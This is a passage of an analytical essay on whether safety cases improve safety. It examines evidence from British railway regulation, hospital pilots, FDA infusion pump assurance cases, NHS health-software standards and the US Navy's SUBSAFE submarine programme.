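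In April 1994 the government began to privatise British Rail, the state company that ran the national network, and divided it into about 100 organisations. Many people feared that the division would make the railway less safe. Under *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, companies that ran track, trains or stations needed an accepted safety case and had to follow it. According to notes by the computer scientist Chris Johnson, a safety case contained a safety policy, a risk assessment, a description of the safety management system and the measures for controlling risk.

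The Railway Inspectorate, then part of HSE, accepted the safety cases of the companies that controlled the track, chiefly Railtrack. Train operators, which were Railtrack's customers, submitted theirs to Railtrack, and the Inspectorate checked only that Railtrack had considered them properly. In 2000 the Health and Safety Commission recommended moving the review of operators' safety cases to HSE, according to Hansard (2002), the record of parliamentary proceedings. New regulations took effect on 31 December 2000.

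The 2006 change came from a European directive intended to harmonise railway safety law. The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006, known as ROGS, replaced safety cases with certificates for train operators and authorisations for track managers. The Office of Rail Regulation (ORR, now the Office of Rail and Road) issues both on the basis of the company's safety management system.

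| | 1994 to 2000 | 2001 to September 2006 | Since October 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Safety case | Safety case | Safety management system |
| Who approves a main-line train operator | Railtrack, with the Inspectorate checking | HSE | ORR |
| Certain new or altered equipment | Regulator approves it | Regulator approves it | An independent expert verifies it (main-line operators later became exempt) |
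| Heritage railways | Safety case | Safety case | Written safety management system, no certificate |

BOMEL's *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2008) says that one aim of the change was to free inspectors from assessing safety cases so that they could check operations "on the ground". HSE made a similar change offshore the same year.

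In 2006 the railways dropped the safety case and the regulator's acceptance of it, but kept most of the hazard analysis. The Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016) describes the new requirement as "similar" to the old one. Companies must still assess their risks, and a main-line company cannot operate without ORR's permission, which ORR can revoke.

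### Ladbroke Grove and Lord Cullen's inquiry

On 5 October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express, killing 31 people. In *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways*, Andrew Evans of Imperial College London called it by far the most severe accident ever to involve modern trains in Britain. The train operators and Railtrack were subject to the safety case regulations. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years, and the safety cases had not led anyone to fix the problem.

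Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led this one and published his report in two parts in 2001. The government responded by amending the safety case regime. After Part 1, the Health and Safety Commission recommended clarifying that safety cases must cover passengers' escape from a train as well as organised evacuation. Several recommendations from Part 2 became law in April 2003, according to BOMEL.

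Writers on safety often quote Cullen as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". Human Factors 101 attributes the sentence to Part 2 of the Ladbroke Grove report but dates that report 2009 instead of 2001. Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review, which discussed Cullen's findings on railway safety cases, came out in 2009. The wrong date suggests that later writers took the quotation from the Nimrod Review, and the wording may be Haddon-Cave's own. Whoever wrote it, the sentence describes the purpose of safety cases and is not evidence of whether they reduced accidents.

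### The official evaluation

The regulations were due for a review in 2000, but HSE postponed it because of the accidents and inquiries. It then commissioned BOMEL, an engineering consultancy, to do the review, and published the results in 2003 as *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations* (research report RR192). The report covers the regime from 1994 through its later amendments. BOMEL concentrated on recent practice but also tried to establish the position before 1994.

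BOMEL explained the method when using it again for the 2006 regulations. The consultants broke the purpose of the regulations down into objectives, chose measures for each, and compared evidence from sources such as surveys, workshops, interviews and inspectors' records. They connected the objectives to accidents using an "Influence Network", a diagram of factors that affect safety, from drivers' fatigue to company culture and political pressure. At a 2007 workshop, people from the industry scored each factor from 0 to 10 and rated its importance.

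For the value of the regulations, BOMEL used a formula that in simplified form is

benefit = (train accidents prevented) × (deaths per accident) × (value of preventing a death).

The first term is the difficult one because nobody can count prevented accidents. BOMEL had to predict how many accidents would happen with and without the regulations, and a network of expert scores can only express opinions about this as a number.

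This method is especially hard to apply to the years before 1994. Participants in the 2007 workshop had to remember conditions from about a year earlier. Anyone who scored British Rail in 2003 had to remember an organisation that had been broken up nine years before, and had lived through the Ladbroke Grove crash in the meantime. Accident records from before 1994 do not depend on such distant memories.

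The evaluation is more solid on cost. BOMEL sent the industry a questionnaire, and companies making up about half of all duty holders supplied figures. From these it estimated that the regime had cost £51.6 million between 1994 and 2003, of which duty holders paid £44.2 million. The rest went on assessment and audit. A typical company, leaving out heritage railways and Railtrack, spent about £643,000 over the ten years:

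| Activity | Cost to a typical company, 1994 to 2003 |
|---|---|
| Writing and submitting safety cases | £149,000 |
| Getting them accepted | £73,000 |
| Material revisions | £74,000 |
| Audits | £43,000 |
| Three-year review (1997) | £44,000 |
| Other continuing costs | £250,000 |

Railtrack's first safety case alone cost £5 million to prepare. At the other extreme, a heritage railway spent about £36,000 in ten years.

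None of the named headings covers new equipment, so the railway figures measure the cost of the paperwork and its review, about £5 million a year for the whole industry. Offshore companies, by contrast, put most of their spending on the regulations into physical work on the platforms. If preventing a death is worth £1.5 million, the railway regime had to prevent between three and four deaths a year to pay for itself. Train collisions, derailments and overruns killed an average of six people a year between 1967 and 2019, so preventing that many deaths in those accidents alone would have been difficult. The target was more achievable because safety cases also dealt with risks to track workers and to passengers in stations.

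### Fatal accidents before and after each date

*Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns since 1967 and records which of them automatic train protection could have prevented. This equipment brakes a train if the driver passes a red signal or goes too fast.

| Period | Fatal accidents | Preventable by train protection | Not preventable by it | Fatal accidents per billion train-km |
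|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–71 | 25 | 9 | 16 | 11.1 |
| 1972–76 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 1977–81 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1982–86 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 1987–91 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 1992–96 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1997–2001 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2002–06 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2007–11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2012–19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Evans fits a single curve to the whole period, with the accident rate falling by 7.4% a year. More than half of the fall came before the railways adopted safety cases in 1994.

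The decline does seem to have become steeper after 1994. In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007), Evans extended the trends of 1967 to 1993 and compared them with what happened up to 2003. In every class of accident he examined, the privatised railway had fewer accidents than expected from the earlier trends. But there were more deaths in collisions and derailments than expected, because of a single accident at Ladbroke Grove.

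The data in the table allow a rough version of the same test. A curve based only on the accidents of 1967 to 1991 falls by about 4% a year and predicts about 12 accidents between 1997 and 2006, compared with the four that occurred. The prediction is imprecise, because the early data are compatible with anything from about 5 to 28 accidents, but the difference is in the same direction as in Evans's result.

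Supporters of safety cases can fairly cite these figures. However, privatisation began in the same year as the regulations, so the figures measure the combined effect of new owners, new management and new regulations. Evans concluded only that privatisation had not made the railway less safe. A supporter might answer that fragmentation would have caused more accidents without safety cases. But when Evans reviewed railway restructuring in other countries, including Japan, Canada and the United States, he found no evidence that it had harmed safety there, although there were few studies. If restructuring is not usually dangerous, safety cases had less harm to offset.

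Other European railways also improved. Evans (2011), in *Fatal train accidents on Europe's railways*, estimated that fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre across the European Union, Norway and Switzerland fell by 6.3% a year from 1990 to 2009. Britain's rate fell by roughly 15% a year between 1992 and 2011, but that estimate is based on 11 accidents, and the true figure could be from 3% to 25%. Britain may have improved faster than its neighbours during the safety case years, but it had too few accidents to establish this.

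There was no visible rise in fatal accidents after 2006. Evans's curve implies about 3.4 fatal accidents between 2007 and 2019. Britain had one, a derailment at Grayrigg in Cumbria in February 2007, less than five months after the new system took full effect. At the rate Evans's curve implies, the chance of one or none was about one in seven, so the result is a little better than the trend but could easily be luck. If dropping safety cases had doubled the accident rate, the chance of one or none would have been below 1%.

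The run without fatal accidents ended in August 2020, when a train derailed at Carmont in Scotland, killing three people. A collision at Talerddig in Wales killed a passenger in October 2024. Extending Evans's curve gives about 0.7 expected accidents for 2020 to 2024 and about a 15% chance of at least two, so the two accidents are not yet a sign of a worsening trend. ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025) still describes the British record as one of the best in the world, and credits "sustained focus and investment".

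Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles provide another check. They are more common, with 196 between 1967 and 2019, and new signalling equipment on trains does little to prevent them. Their rate fell from 10.2 per billion train-kilometres in 1987–91 to 5.0 in 2002–06 and 1.7 in 2017–19, with no obvious break in 1994 or 2006. However, motorists' behaviour and the design of level crossings heavily affect these accidents, so a railway company's safety case may have had little influence on them.

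### Train protection, track and rolling stock

The best-documented rival explanation is the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), a simpler form of automatic protection. The Health and Safety Commission recommended regulations on train protection in 1998, before Ladbroke Grove, and the railway finished fitting TPWS in 2003, according to Hansard (2004).

Its effect is visible in the number of signals passed at danger, the precursor to the Ladbroke Grove collision. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* reports that these fell from 771 in 1994/95 to 596 in 1999/2000. This was a decline of about 5% a year under safety cases, before TPWS was in general use, and better training or management could explain it. The pattern then changed. BOMEL reproduces these counts from the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body:

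| | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signals passed at danger | 383 | 392 | 357 | 338 | 350 |
| Those in the highest risk band | 105 | 54 | 29 | 22 | 18 |
| Broken rails | 444 | 379 | 333 | 317 | 227 |
| Signal failures on the unsafe side | 1,486 | 1,189 | 858 | 688 | 617 |

Drivers passed almost as many red signals in 2006 as in 2002, but the number of highly dangerous cases fell by 83%. TPWS would produce this pattern because it often stops a train shortly after the signal, before it can reach another train. If safety cases had made drivers or managers more careful, the total should have fallen too. The trade magazine RAIL noted that no train passing a red signal had caused a fatal accident since TPWS was introduced. As with the North Sea shutdown valves, the remedy was a rule requiring a particular piece of equipment.

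Train protection cannot explain the whole improvement, though. Evans judged that it could not have prevented 49 of the 81 accidents. Accidents of this kind fell from four in 1992–96 to one in 1997–2001, before the railway had finished fitting TPWS. The timing fits safety cases better than TPWS, but if the underlying rate had stayed the same, a fall at least this large would happen by chance about one time in seven.

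The condition of the track is another possible explanation. The one accident of 1997–2001 that train protection could not have prevented happened at Hatfield in October 2000, when a cracked rail broke under an express. Railtrack then inspected and replaced rails across the network, and Network Rail took over from it in 2002. Broken rails fell by almost half between 2002 and 2006. Railtrack had operated under a safety case for years before Hatfield, so the accident is a more likely cause of the fall than the safety case. The regime might still have helped the railway to organise the work, but it is impossible to tell from the counts.

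New rolling stock probably contributed less to the improvement in safety than one would expect. Operators were withdrawing "Mark 1" carriages, which protected passengers poorly in a crash, during the same years. Stronger carriages should reduce the number of deaths in each accident, but they do little to prevent collisions, and the improvement was a fall in the frequency of accidents. Evans found an average of 5.0 deaths per accident in trains with Mark 1 or older carriages and 4.3 in newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He found no significant trend over time in deaths per accident.

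Some accident precursors became more common under safety cases. Recorded misuse of level crossings by pedestrians doubled between 2002 and 2006. The number of buckled rails rose from 22 to 137 in one year, most likely because of hot weather, and then fell to 32. The last years of the regime could therefore look like a success or a failure to someone who looked at only one precursor.

### The reviews of the 2006 regulations

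ORR paid for a four-year evaluation of the new system. BOMEL's plan for it assumed that risk would have stayed "reasonably constant" if safety cases had continued. This is a poor counterfactual because the industry's fatal accident rate had been falling for decades. At Evans's 7.4% a year, the rate would drop by about a quarter in four years regardless of the regulations, and the evaluation would have attributed that fall to ROGS.

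The final report, GL Noble Denton's *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2010), relies heavily on surveys. In the last of the four surveys, 16 of 23 respondents agreed that safety standards were the same under ROGS. Nine of 15 said the new safety management systems had not affected safety. Eight of 15 said maintaining one cost about as much as maintaining a safety case, though about half of those who answered said applying for a certificate was cheaper and quicker.

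These answers suggest that companies experienced the change as a modest simplification. The sample was tiny, and the respondents were responsible for safety, so they had reason to say that standards had held up. Their reports about inspections are more useful, because they could observe the inspections themselves. Eleven of 18 said that inspectors' visits lasted as long as they had under safety cases. The proportion of visits lasting six to eight hours rose from about 5% to 20%, but that 20% was only three of 15 visits. The promised shift from reading documents to inspecting the railway was either small or hard for companies to notice.

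The Department for Transport relied on that evaluation for its 2016 review and added a survey of 56 organisations, 71% of which thought ROGS was working well. The review also said that officials had originally expected the regulations to cost business £5.0–9.4 million a year. BOMEL had put the cost of continuing with safety cases at about £5.5 million for 2006. The two figures are not strictly comparable because ROGS covered more types of work, but they do not suggest that abolishing safety cases saved much money. The department's *Second post implementation review of the ROGS*, due in 2021, recommended keeping the regulations.

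### How far the comparison can be pushed

The record after 2006 is reasonable evidence that a mature railway can give up formal safety cases without a large increase in fatal accidents. It is much weaker evidence about whether introducing them had helped, because any lasting improvements they had prompted would have remained after they were abolished. Companies kept their risk assessments, their staff and the habits they had formed in twelve years of writing safety cases, and TPWS remained on the trains.

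TPWS also makes the 2006 comparison less certain than it looks from the arithmetic, because it may have lowered the expected accident rate well below Evans's long-run curve. If only one accident was expected between 2007 and 2019, a doubling of the risk could easily have gone undetected.

Heritage railways would provide a better test of whether outside approval prevents accidents. They had to write safety cases before 2006, but afterwards they needed only a written safety management system, without a certificate, while main-line companies still needed ORR's permission. If outside approval works, heritage railways' accident record should have worsened relative to the main line's after 2006.

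The small number of events again makes any effect hard to detect. Minor railways, most of them heritage lines, reported 44 incidents in 2005 besides a fatal level crossing collision, but 41 of these were deaths or injuries to individuals, such as a fall from a platform. Only three were operational failures, which safety cases are mainly meant to prevent. If such failures had doubled from three to six a year after 2006, researchers would need about eight years of records on each side of the change to have a good chance of detecting the increase. They would also need to check that railways without a certificate kept reporting failures as fully as before.

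## Hospitals and medical devices: safety cases tried in health care

Patients are harmed far more often than trains crash, so studies in health care can avoid the shortage of accidents that weakens the railway and offshore evidence. If staff in an admissions unit made ten harmful prescribing errors a month and a safety case halved that number, researchers would have a good chance of detecting the change by comparing about five months of records from before the safety case with five from after. Safety cases have been tried for hospital care, drug pumps and software, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for any of them.

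### Nine hospitals write safety cases

From 2011 to 2016, nine UK hospitals took part in the Safer Clinical Systems programme, which a team at the University of Warwick developed and the Health Foundation, a charity, paid for. Eight took part until 2014, then five of them continued and a ninth joined. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme as the first documented attempt to apply safety cases to clinical pathways, the steps through which a group of patients receives care. The pathways included prescribing for emergency patients, handovers between day and night staff, and treatment for sepsis.

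Each hospital formed a team of clinicians and managers to map its pathway, search for ways it could fail, introduce controls and measure the results. The team then wrote a safety case containing the hazards and controls, a "safety claim" about how safe the pathway now was, and a "confidence argument" explaining how the team had made the risks ALARP. The intended readers were the hospital's own executives and board. No regulator would review the safety case, so the programme tested only the writing of safety cases and not a safety case regime.

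The evaluators carried out 143 interviews, observed the teams for more than 850 hours and analysed 13 of the 14 expected safety cases, because one hospital never produced its last one.

The teams did best at finding hazards. The typical safety case listed 22, with a range of 5 to 99. Some hazards were new even to experienced staff, who learned in the process how their colleagues actually did things. This supports the argument that writing a safety case can expose problems, although the teams might have found the same hazards just by mapping the pathway.

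The teams had more trouble controlling the risks they found. They could clarify who was responsible for a task or improve communication, but they could not hire more nurses or make incompatible computer systems work together. They often fell back on training and new procedures, which Liberati and colleagues consider weaker measures. An observer at one meeting noted that staff did not write down some desirable changes because they thought them impossible.

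No team made an unambiguous safety claim backed by a strong argument, and none explicitly discussed whether risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Some listed their activities instead. The team that found 99 ways for its pathway to fail wrote that reliability was still unacceptably low and that the pathway needed radical redesign. Most of these documents were therefore closer to hazard reports than to safety cases in the strict sense. But reporting danger frankly is better than expressing false confidence, as the Nimrod safety case team did with far more money and technical expertise.

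### How senior leaders responded

The evaluators also interviewed executives and board members. Some welcomed the safety cases, and one said an unsafe part of the system would always become a priority. Others could not see what a safety case added to the risk register their hospital already kept.

The hardest question was whether to spend money on a hazard that had not yet hurt anyone when other hazards already had. One leader compared this to councils that wait for a death before paying for a pedestrian crossing. Another feared that safety cases would divert money to whichever pathway had one. This concern is reasonable, since a hospital has hundreds of pathways and a board that has studied only one cannot rank it against the rest. But a board that always puts past accidents first will get little benefit from any method of finding hazards in advance.

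Even the hospital's leaders could not control some problems, such as staffing levels and delays in discharging patients. An offshore operator may have to stop production if it cannot make its platform safe enough, but a hospital can't easily close its emergency department. Nobody outside these hospitals could demand a remedy.

### From hazard to abandoned control

In one project on surgery, the team identified the hazard of patients reaching the operating theatre without a complete perioperative care plan, which sets out their care before, during and after an operation. As a control, the team proposed making the relevant documents available in theatre through the hospital's computer system. But the hospital was unsure whether it would renew its IT contract, and the team abandoned the idea.

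Woodcock, Liberati and Dixon-Woods (2019) report in *A mixed-methods study of challenges experienced by clinical teams in measuring improvement* that the share of patients with a complete plan rose from 65% to 78% even without the IT change. They thought it difficult to attribute this rise to the project. If the IT change had gone ahead, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made it look like the cause. The measure also does not show whether any patient avoided harm, because staff can complete a plan and then not follow it.

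Two later projects explicitly aimed to develop the safety case approach. Both stalled after diagnosing the hazards, and neither team introduced any controls. Only one safety case was missing from the whole programme, so at least one of these hospitals must have submitted one without having any new controls in place.

### Why the programme could not show an effect on patients

The evaluation did not establish whether the programme reduced harm to patients. The teams chose their own measures, 67 in all, and many tracked steps in care, such as whether a patient's medicines were correct 24 hours after admission. One team counted unplanned readmissions of older patients, which is closer to an outcome, but found that its hospital had been calculating them wrongly.

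Woodcock and colleagues found basic problems at every stage of measurement. Some teams were so eager to fix hazards that they made changes before collecting baseline data. This was good for patients but made it impossible to tell how much the changes had helped. Another team recorded the time of a diagnostic test but not the date, so it could not distinguish a wait of 4 hours from one of 28. Several teams reported improvements without the statistical analysis to support them.

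The evaluators studied only hospitals in the programme, so even with better records they would have had no comparison group. The organisers could have had all eight original hospitals work on the same pathway, record one agreed type of harm from the outset, and start their safety cases at different times chosen by lot. The evaluators could then have compared harm at the hospitals that had started with harm at those still waiting.

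Liberati and colleagues concluded that safety cases were promising in principle, but that health care would have to overcome substantial challenges before using them more widely, particularly in regulation. They also noted that other industries employ trained safety engineers to design risk controls, while these hospitals relied on clinicians with other duties. The programme is therefore reasonable evidence that clinicians can use safety cases to find hazards but will struggle to remove them, and much weaker evidence about what specialists and a demanding regulator could achieve.

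### Infusion pumps in the United States

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a programmed rate. From 2005 to 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps. FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010) reports more than 500 deaths among these events. Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times in the same period. Fourteen of the recalls were Class I, meaning the fault had a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death.

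The FDA had dealt with faults one at a time, and the same kinds kept recurring. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) traced many of them to poor design. In one pump, a software fault called a "key bounce" sometimes registered one press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who entered a dose of 10 could have programmed 100.

In April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance asking manufacturers to include an assurance case when they applied to sell a new or modified infusion pump. To address key bounce, where one key press registers as several, a manufacturer might claim that the pump registers each press once and support this with repeated keypad tests. It might add that the pump requires confirmation of any unusually large dose. A reviewer could then ask whether nurses confirm such warnings without reading them.

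In August 2010 an FDA official judged the first assurance cases inadequate, according to Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). In December 2014 the FDA's final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), recommended assurance cases but did not strictly require them. Makers still had a strong incentive to comply because they needed the FDA's clearance to sell their pumps.

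In a pilot, the FDA studied 30 applications from April 2010 to August 2012. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that assurance cases led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn applications. The FDA's review time didn't change significantly, but makers took longer to answer its questions. These results measure the approval process. Clearances could have risen because makers designed better pumps, or only because they explained them better.

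There is no before-and-after comparison of patient harm. Sujan and colleagues noted in 2016 that the FDA had published no update on incident rates since introducing assurance cases. The FDA's total for 2005 to 2009 averages about three Class I recall events a year, while MedDeviceGuide, an industry website, counts 11 in 2014 and 27 in both 2020 and 2025. However, the website includes implanted pumps, which the FDA left out, and it may count recalls differently. Recalls can also increase because a regulator is looking harder for faults.

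The FDA made other changes at the same time. It inspected all 20 registered makers, starting in November 2011, offered to check their software and encouraged users to report problems. The inspections could have improved the pumps without assurance cases, and the call for reports could have raised the number of recorded events even if pumps became safer. Many pumps in use were also older models, and makers had to submit an assurance case only for new or modified designs. American hospitals and other health care providers already had more than two million pumps in 2006.

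A fairer study would compare pumps cleared with and without an assurance case over the same years, counting serious events per pump in use. The FDA was receiving about 11,000 reports a year before 2010, so there should be enough events for a comparison. The main difficulties would be finding out how many pumps of each model hospitals use and adjusting for the age of the designs.

### Health software in England

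England has had two safety standards for health software since 2009. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that uses the product. Each requires a clinical safety case, prepared under a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician with safety training. The manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each customer has to write its own because the risks depend on local use.

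Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information requests to ask 239 National Health Service (NHS) organisations how many products had these documents. Of the 204 that replied, 178 reported a total of 14,747 products in use, counting a product again for each organisation that used it. Where organisations gave details, 17.3% of products had both documents, 13.3% had one and 70.1% had neither. (The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because some organisations answered only some of the questions.)

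The share of systems with both documents varied widely between organisations. Central London Community Healthcare NHS Trust's *FOI/25/360* lists both for 32 of the trust's 48 systems. Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust had both for 11 of about 135, but its total included systems that predated the requirement. It also warned that other organisations might define an eligible system differently.

Lack of staff is part of the explanation. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, which covers a follow-up analysis from August 2026, reports an average of about one full-time clinical safety officer per organisation, though this probably overstates the time available. Each organisation has an average of 83 products, which leaves less than three working days per product per year.

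Enforcement is also weak. Organisations need only "have regard to" the present versions of the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards legal requirements. Parliament has since changed this duty to "must comply", and NHS England, which runs the health service, expects future versions to carry the stronger duty. Its consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to its *Clinical Risk Management*.

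### What missing documents do to an estimate of effect

Low compliance would hide much of the benefit of safety cases in any national comparison. If incidents are spread evenly across products, then

national fall in incidents = (share of products with safety cases) × (fall for each of those products).

Suppose that having both documents halves a product's incidents and that having only one does nothing. The table shows the national effect and the total number of incidents, before and after the change, that researchers would need to count to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

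| Share of products with both documents | National fall in incidents | Incidents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | about 70 |
| 50% | 25% | about 380 |
| 17.3% | 9% | about 3,800 |

At the present level of compliance, even very effective safety cases would improve national results only slightly, and any other change in the health service could mask that improvement. A disappointing national trend would therefore be poor evidence against safety cases, but fair evidence against the policy as the NHS has carried it out, since a requirement that most organisations ignore cannot protect many patients.

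Even 17.3% may be too high, because Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the documents. They acknowledge that some safety cases are barely altered templates or copies from other organisations. But staff may also have assessed some products without keeping a record.

Comparing products with and without safety cases would avoid the dilution but introduce other biases. Well-run hospitals are probably more likely both to write safety cases and to prevent harm in other ways. They may also report more incidents, which would make their products look more dangerous. Some faults stay hidden for years. Errors in one version of QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, affected more than 260,000 people between 2009 and 2016.

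Many hospitals use the same product, but because compliance is patchy, only some have written their own safety case for it. Researchers could compare incidents with that product across hospitals, which would hold the software constant and test the value of the local safety case. If NHS England begins to enforce the new standards region by region, researchers could also compare incidents before and after enforcement in each region with those in regions still waiting.

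### The 2016 review and its advice

Sujan and colleagues had already reviewed the use of safety cases in the car, aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and railway industries to examine whether health care should adopt them. In early 2011, experts on each industry did quick literature reviews, other experts checked them, and a workshop discussed the findings. The researchers acknowledged that this method could miss information and introduce bias. Beyond anecdotes and mostly academic case studies, they found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them, which reflects the general shortage of controlled studies.

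The review advised using safety cases in health care for an "exposition of risk", at least at first, and not as a regulatory test of whether care is acceptably safe. Hospitals had little experience of assessing risks in advance, and health care had no agreed equivalent of ALARP. The review therefore recommended that national health systems define acceptable risk, regulators coordinate their approaches, hospitals write explicit accounts of their risks, and researchers test whether any of this improves safety.

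The results of Safer Clinical Systems fit this advice well. The hospital teams described risks well but were poor at arguing that they had made those risks acceptable. The two projects are not wholly independent, because the Health Foundation funded both and Sujan worked at Warwick, but a separate team evaluated the programme.

The weakness of the advice is that describing a risk does not oblige anyone to reduce it, as the hospital teams found. Sujan and colleagues also thought hospitals would need assurance from regulators that being open about risks would not count against them. If regulators promised to take no action at all, they would give up the power that led offshore operators to change their equipment. They could instead promise not to punish a hospital for disclosing a hazard, but still set a deadline for dealing with it.

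## Submarines and airliner software: good safety records without safety cases

The US Navy's submarine fleet and the makers of airliner software have reached very low accident rates without writing safety cases. If their records hold up, safety cases are not necessary for safety. The two records would not show that the alternatives are better in general, because critics of safety cases pick these examples for their success, and American refineries had a poor record without safety cases.

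### The Thresher and the SUBSAFE programme

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's account of what probably happened. A brazed pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but ice blocked the air pipes.

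The Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. During its last maintenance period, shipyard inspectors tested 145 of them, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found that 14% were substandard. That rate implied more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine, but it still went to sea.

The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later and issued the requirements that December. The programme is deliberately limited to keeping water out of the submarine and making sure the crew can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy draws a boundary around the structures and equipment that matter for flooding and applies the strictest rules only inside it.

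Inside the boundary, certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* defines this as a statement of fact about quality, based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. A welder's signed record and the test results for the weld would qualify. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, even if the weld is good. It does not accept calculated accident probabilities because usually nobody can verify them. Much of the predicted improvement on North Sea platforms came from such calculations.

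The Navy also divides authority among three offices. Program managers are responsible for cost and schedule but may choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety office runs the program and audits the other two. Any of the three can halt certification until the others resolve its concern.

Auditors check each submarine's records and a sample of its equipment before sea trials. Other audits examine the shipyards, contractors and Navy offices that do the work. Certification continues throughout the submarine's life. Whenever workers open something inside the boundary, they must document the work and show that they restored it to its certified condition. This requirement guards against the kind of decline in maintenance that HSE found on North Sea platforms with accepted safety cases.

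### How much the loss record proves

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and none with SUBSAFE certification since. *Engineering a Safer World* lists 15 losses for the same period and extends the record to 2010:

| Period | Submarines lost outside combat | Years of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1915–27 | 7 | 1915, 1917, 1920 (two), 1923, 1926, 1927 |
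| 1928–38 | 0 | |
| 1939–44 | 5 | 1939, 1941, 1942, 1943, 1944 |
| 1945–63 | 3 | 1949 (Cochino), 1958 (Stickleback), 1963 (Thresher) |
| 1964–2010 | 1 | 1968 (Scorpion, not certified) |

The Navy is usually said to have gone from losing one submarine every three years to losing almost none. If the loss rate had stayed constant from 1915 to 2010, the chance of at least 15 of the 16 losses falling before 1964 would be about 1 in 3,000. But the early losses involved much more primitive submarines, and the loss rate had already dropped by 1945.

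The evidence is much weaker if the comparison starts in 1945. Three of the four losses since then happened in the first 19 of 66 years. If the loss rate had been constant, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. Leaving out the Thresher, because its loss prompted the programme, raises the probability to about 20%. The record is consistent with a highly effective programme, but the number of losses alone cannot rule out luck or better submarine design.

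The loss of the Scorpion provides little evidence either way. The Navy had shortened her overhaul and deferred the SUBSAFE inspections and design changes. But according to the book, she was most likely lost because one of her own torpedoes exploded, a hazard SUBSAFE does not cover.

The physical changes are more persuasive than the count. Designers added remote controls for closing seawater valves and improved the system for blowing the ballast tanks, which addressed the two failures that sank the Thresher. Specific equipment deserves part of the credit, as it does with shutdown valves in the North Sea and train protection on the railways.

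The programme also deteriorated without the loss of any certified submarine. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency and, in Sullivan's words, standards "beginning to be seen as goals" instead of firm requirements. The Navy learned this from audits and lesser incidents, and could not have learned it from losses alone.

### A rival model, or a close relative?

Leveson treats SUBSAFE as evidence that organisations can run very dangerous technology safely through fixed requirements, verified evidence and constant checking. She argues in her book that most of the programme's important components would also work in commercial companies.

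Wilkinson, who also disputed her claim about offshore accident rates, replied that the comparison is weak. The Navy runs a fairly uniform fleet with a few classes of submarine. Offshore companies operate drilling rigs, fixed platforms and floating production ships, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. He thinks detailed prescriptive rules are possible for submarines because the submarines vary so little.

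Leveson partly anticipates this objection in her book, pointing out that SUBSAFE involves about 40,000 people, many of them at private contractors. But those contractors all build to one customer's requirements, and the customer can refuse the finished submarine. Wilkinson is therefore right that a regulator could not easily write one SUBSAFE manual for every offshore installation. His objection is weaker against the programme's other features. A regulator could demand verifiable records, or bar the manager responsible for the schedule from making technical decisions, even if the installations differ.

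SUBSAFE also has much in common with a safety case regime. It has an objective (no loss through flooding), a scope (the certification boundary) and a large body of evidence, and a senior official must approve the package before the submarine sails. It lacks a written argument for each submarine that the evidence is sufficient, because the Navy's manual already specifies what evidence is enough. For example, the records for a weld show that the welder met the standard, and nobody has to argue again that welds of that standard will hold at depth.

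Leveson considers this difference essential. In a 2014 message to a system safety mailing list, headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she wrote that a final report on work done under prescriptive rules is not what she means by a safety case. By that definition, SUBSAFE shows that a fleet can do without individual safety arguments, but it is poor support for a company that also wants to drop evidence, independent review or formal acceptance.

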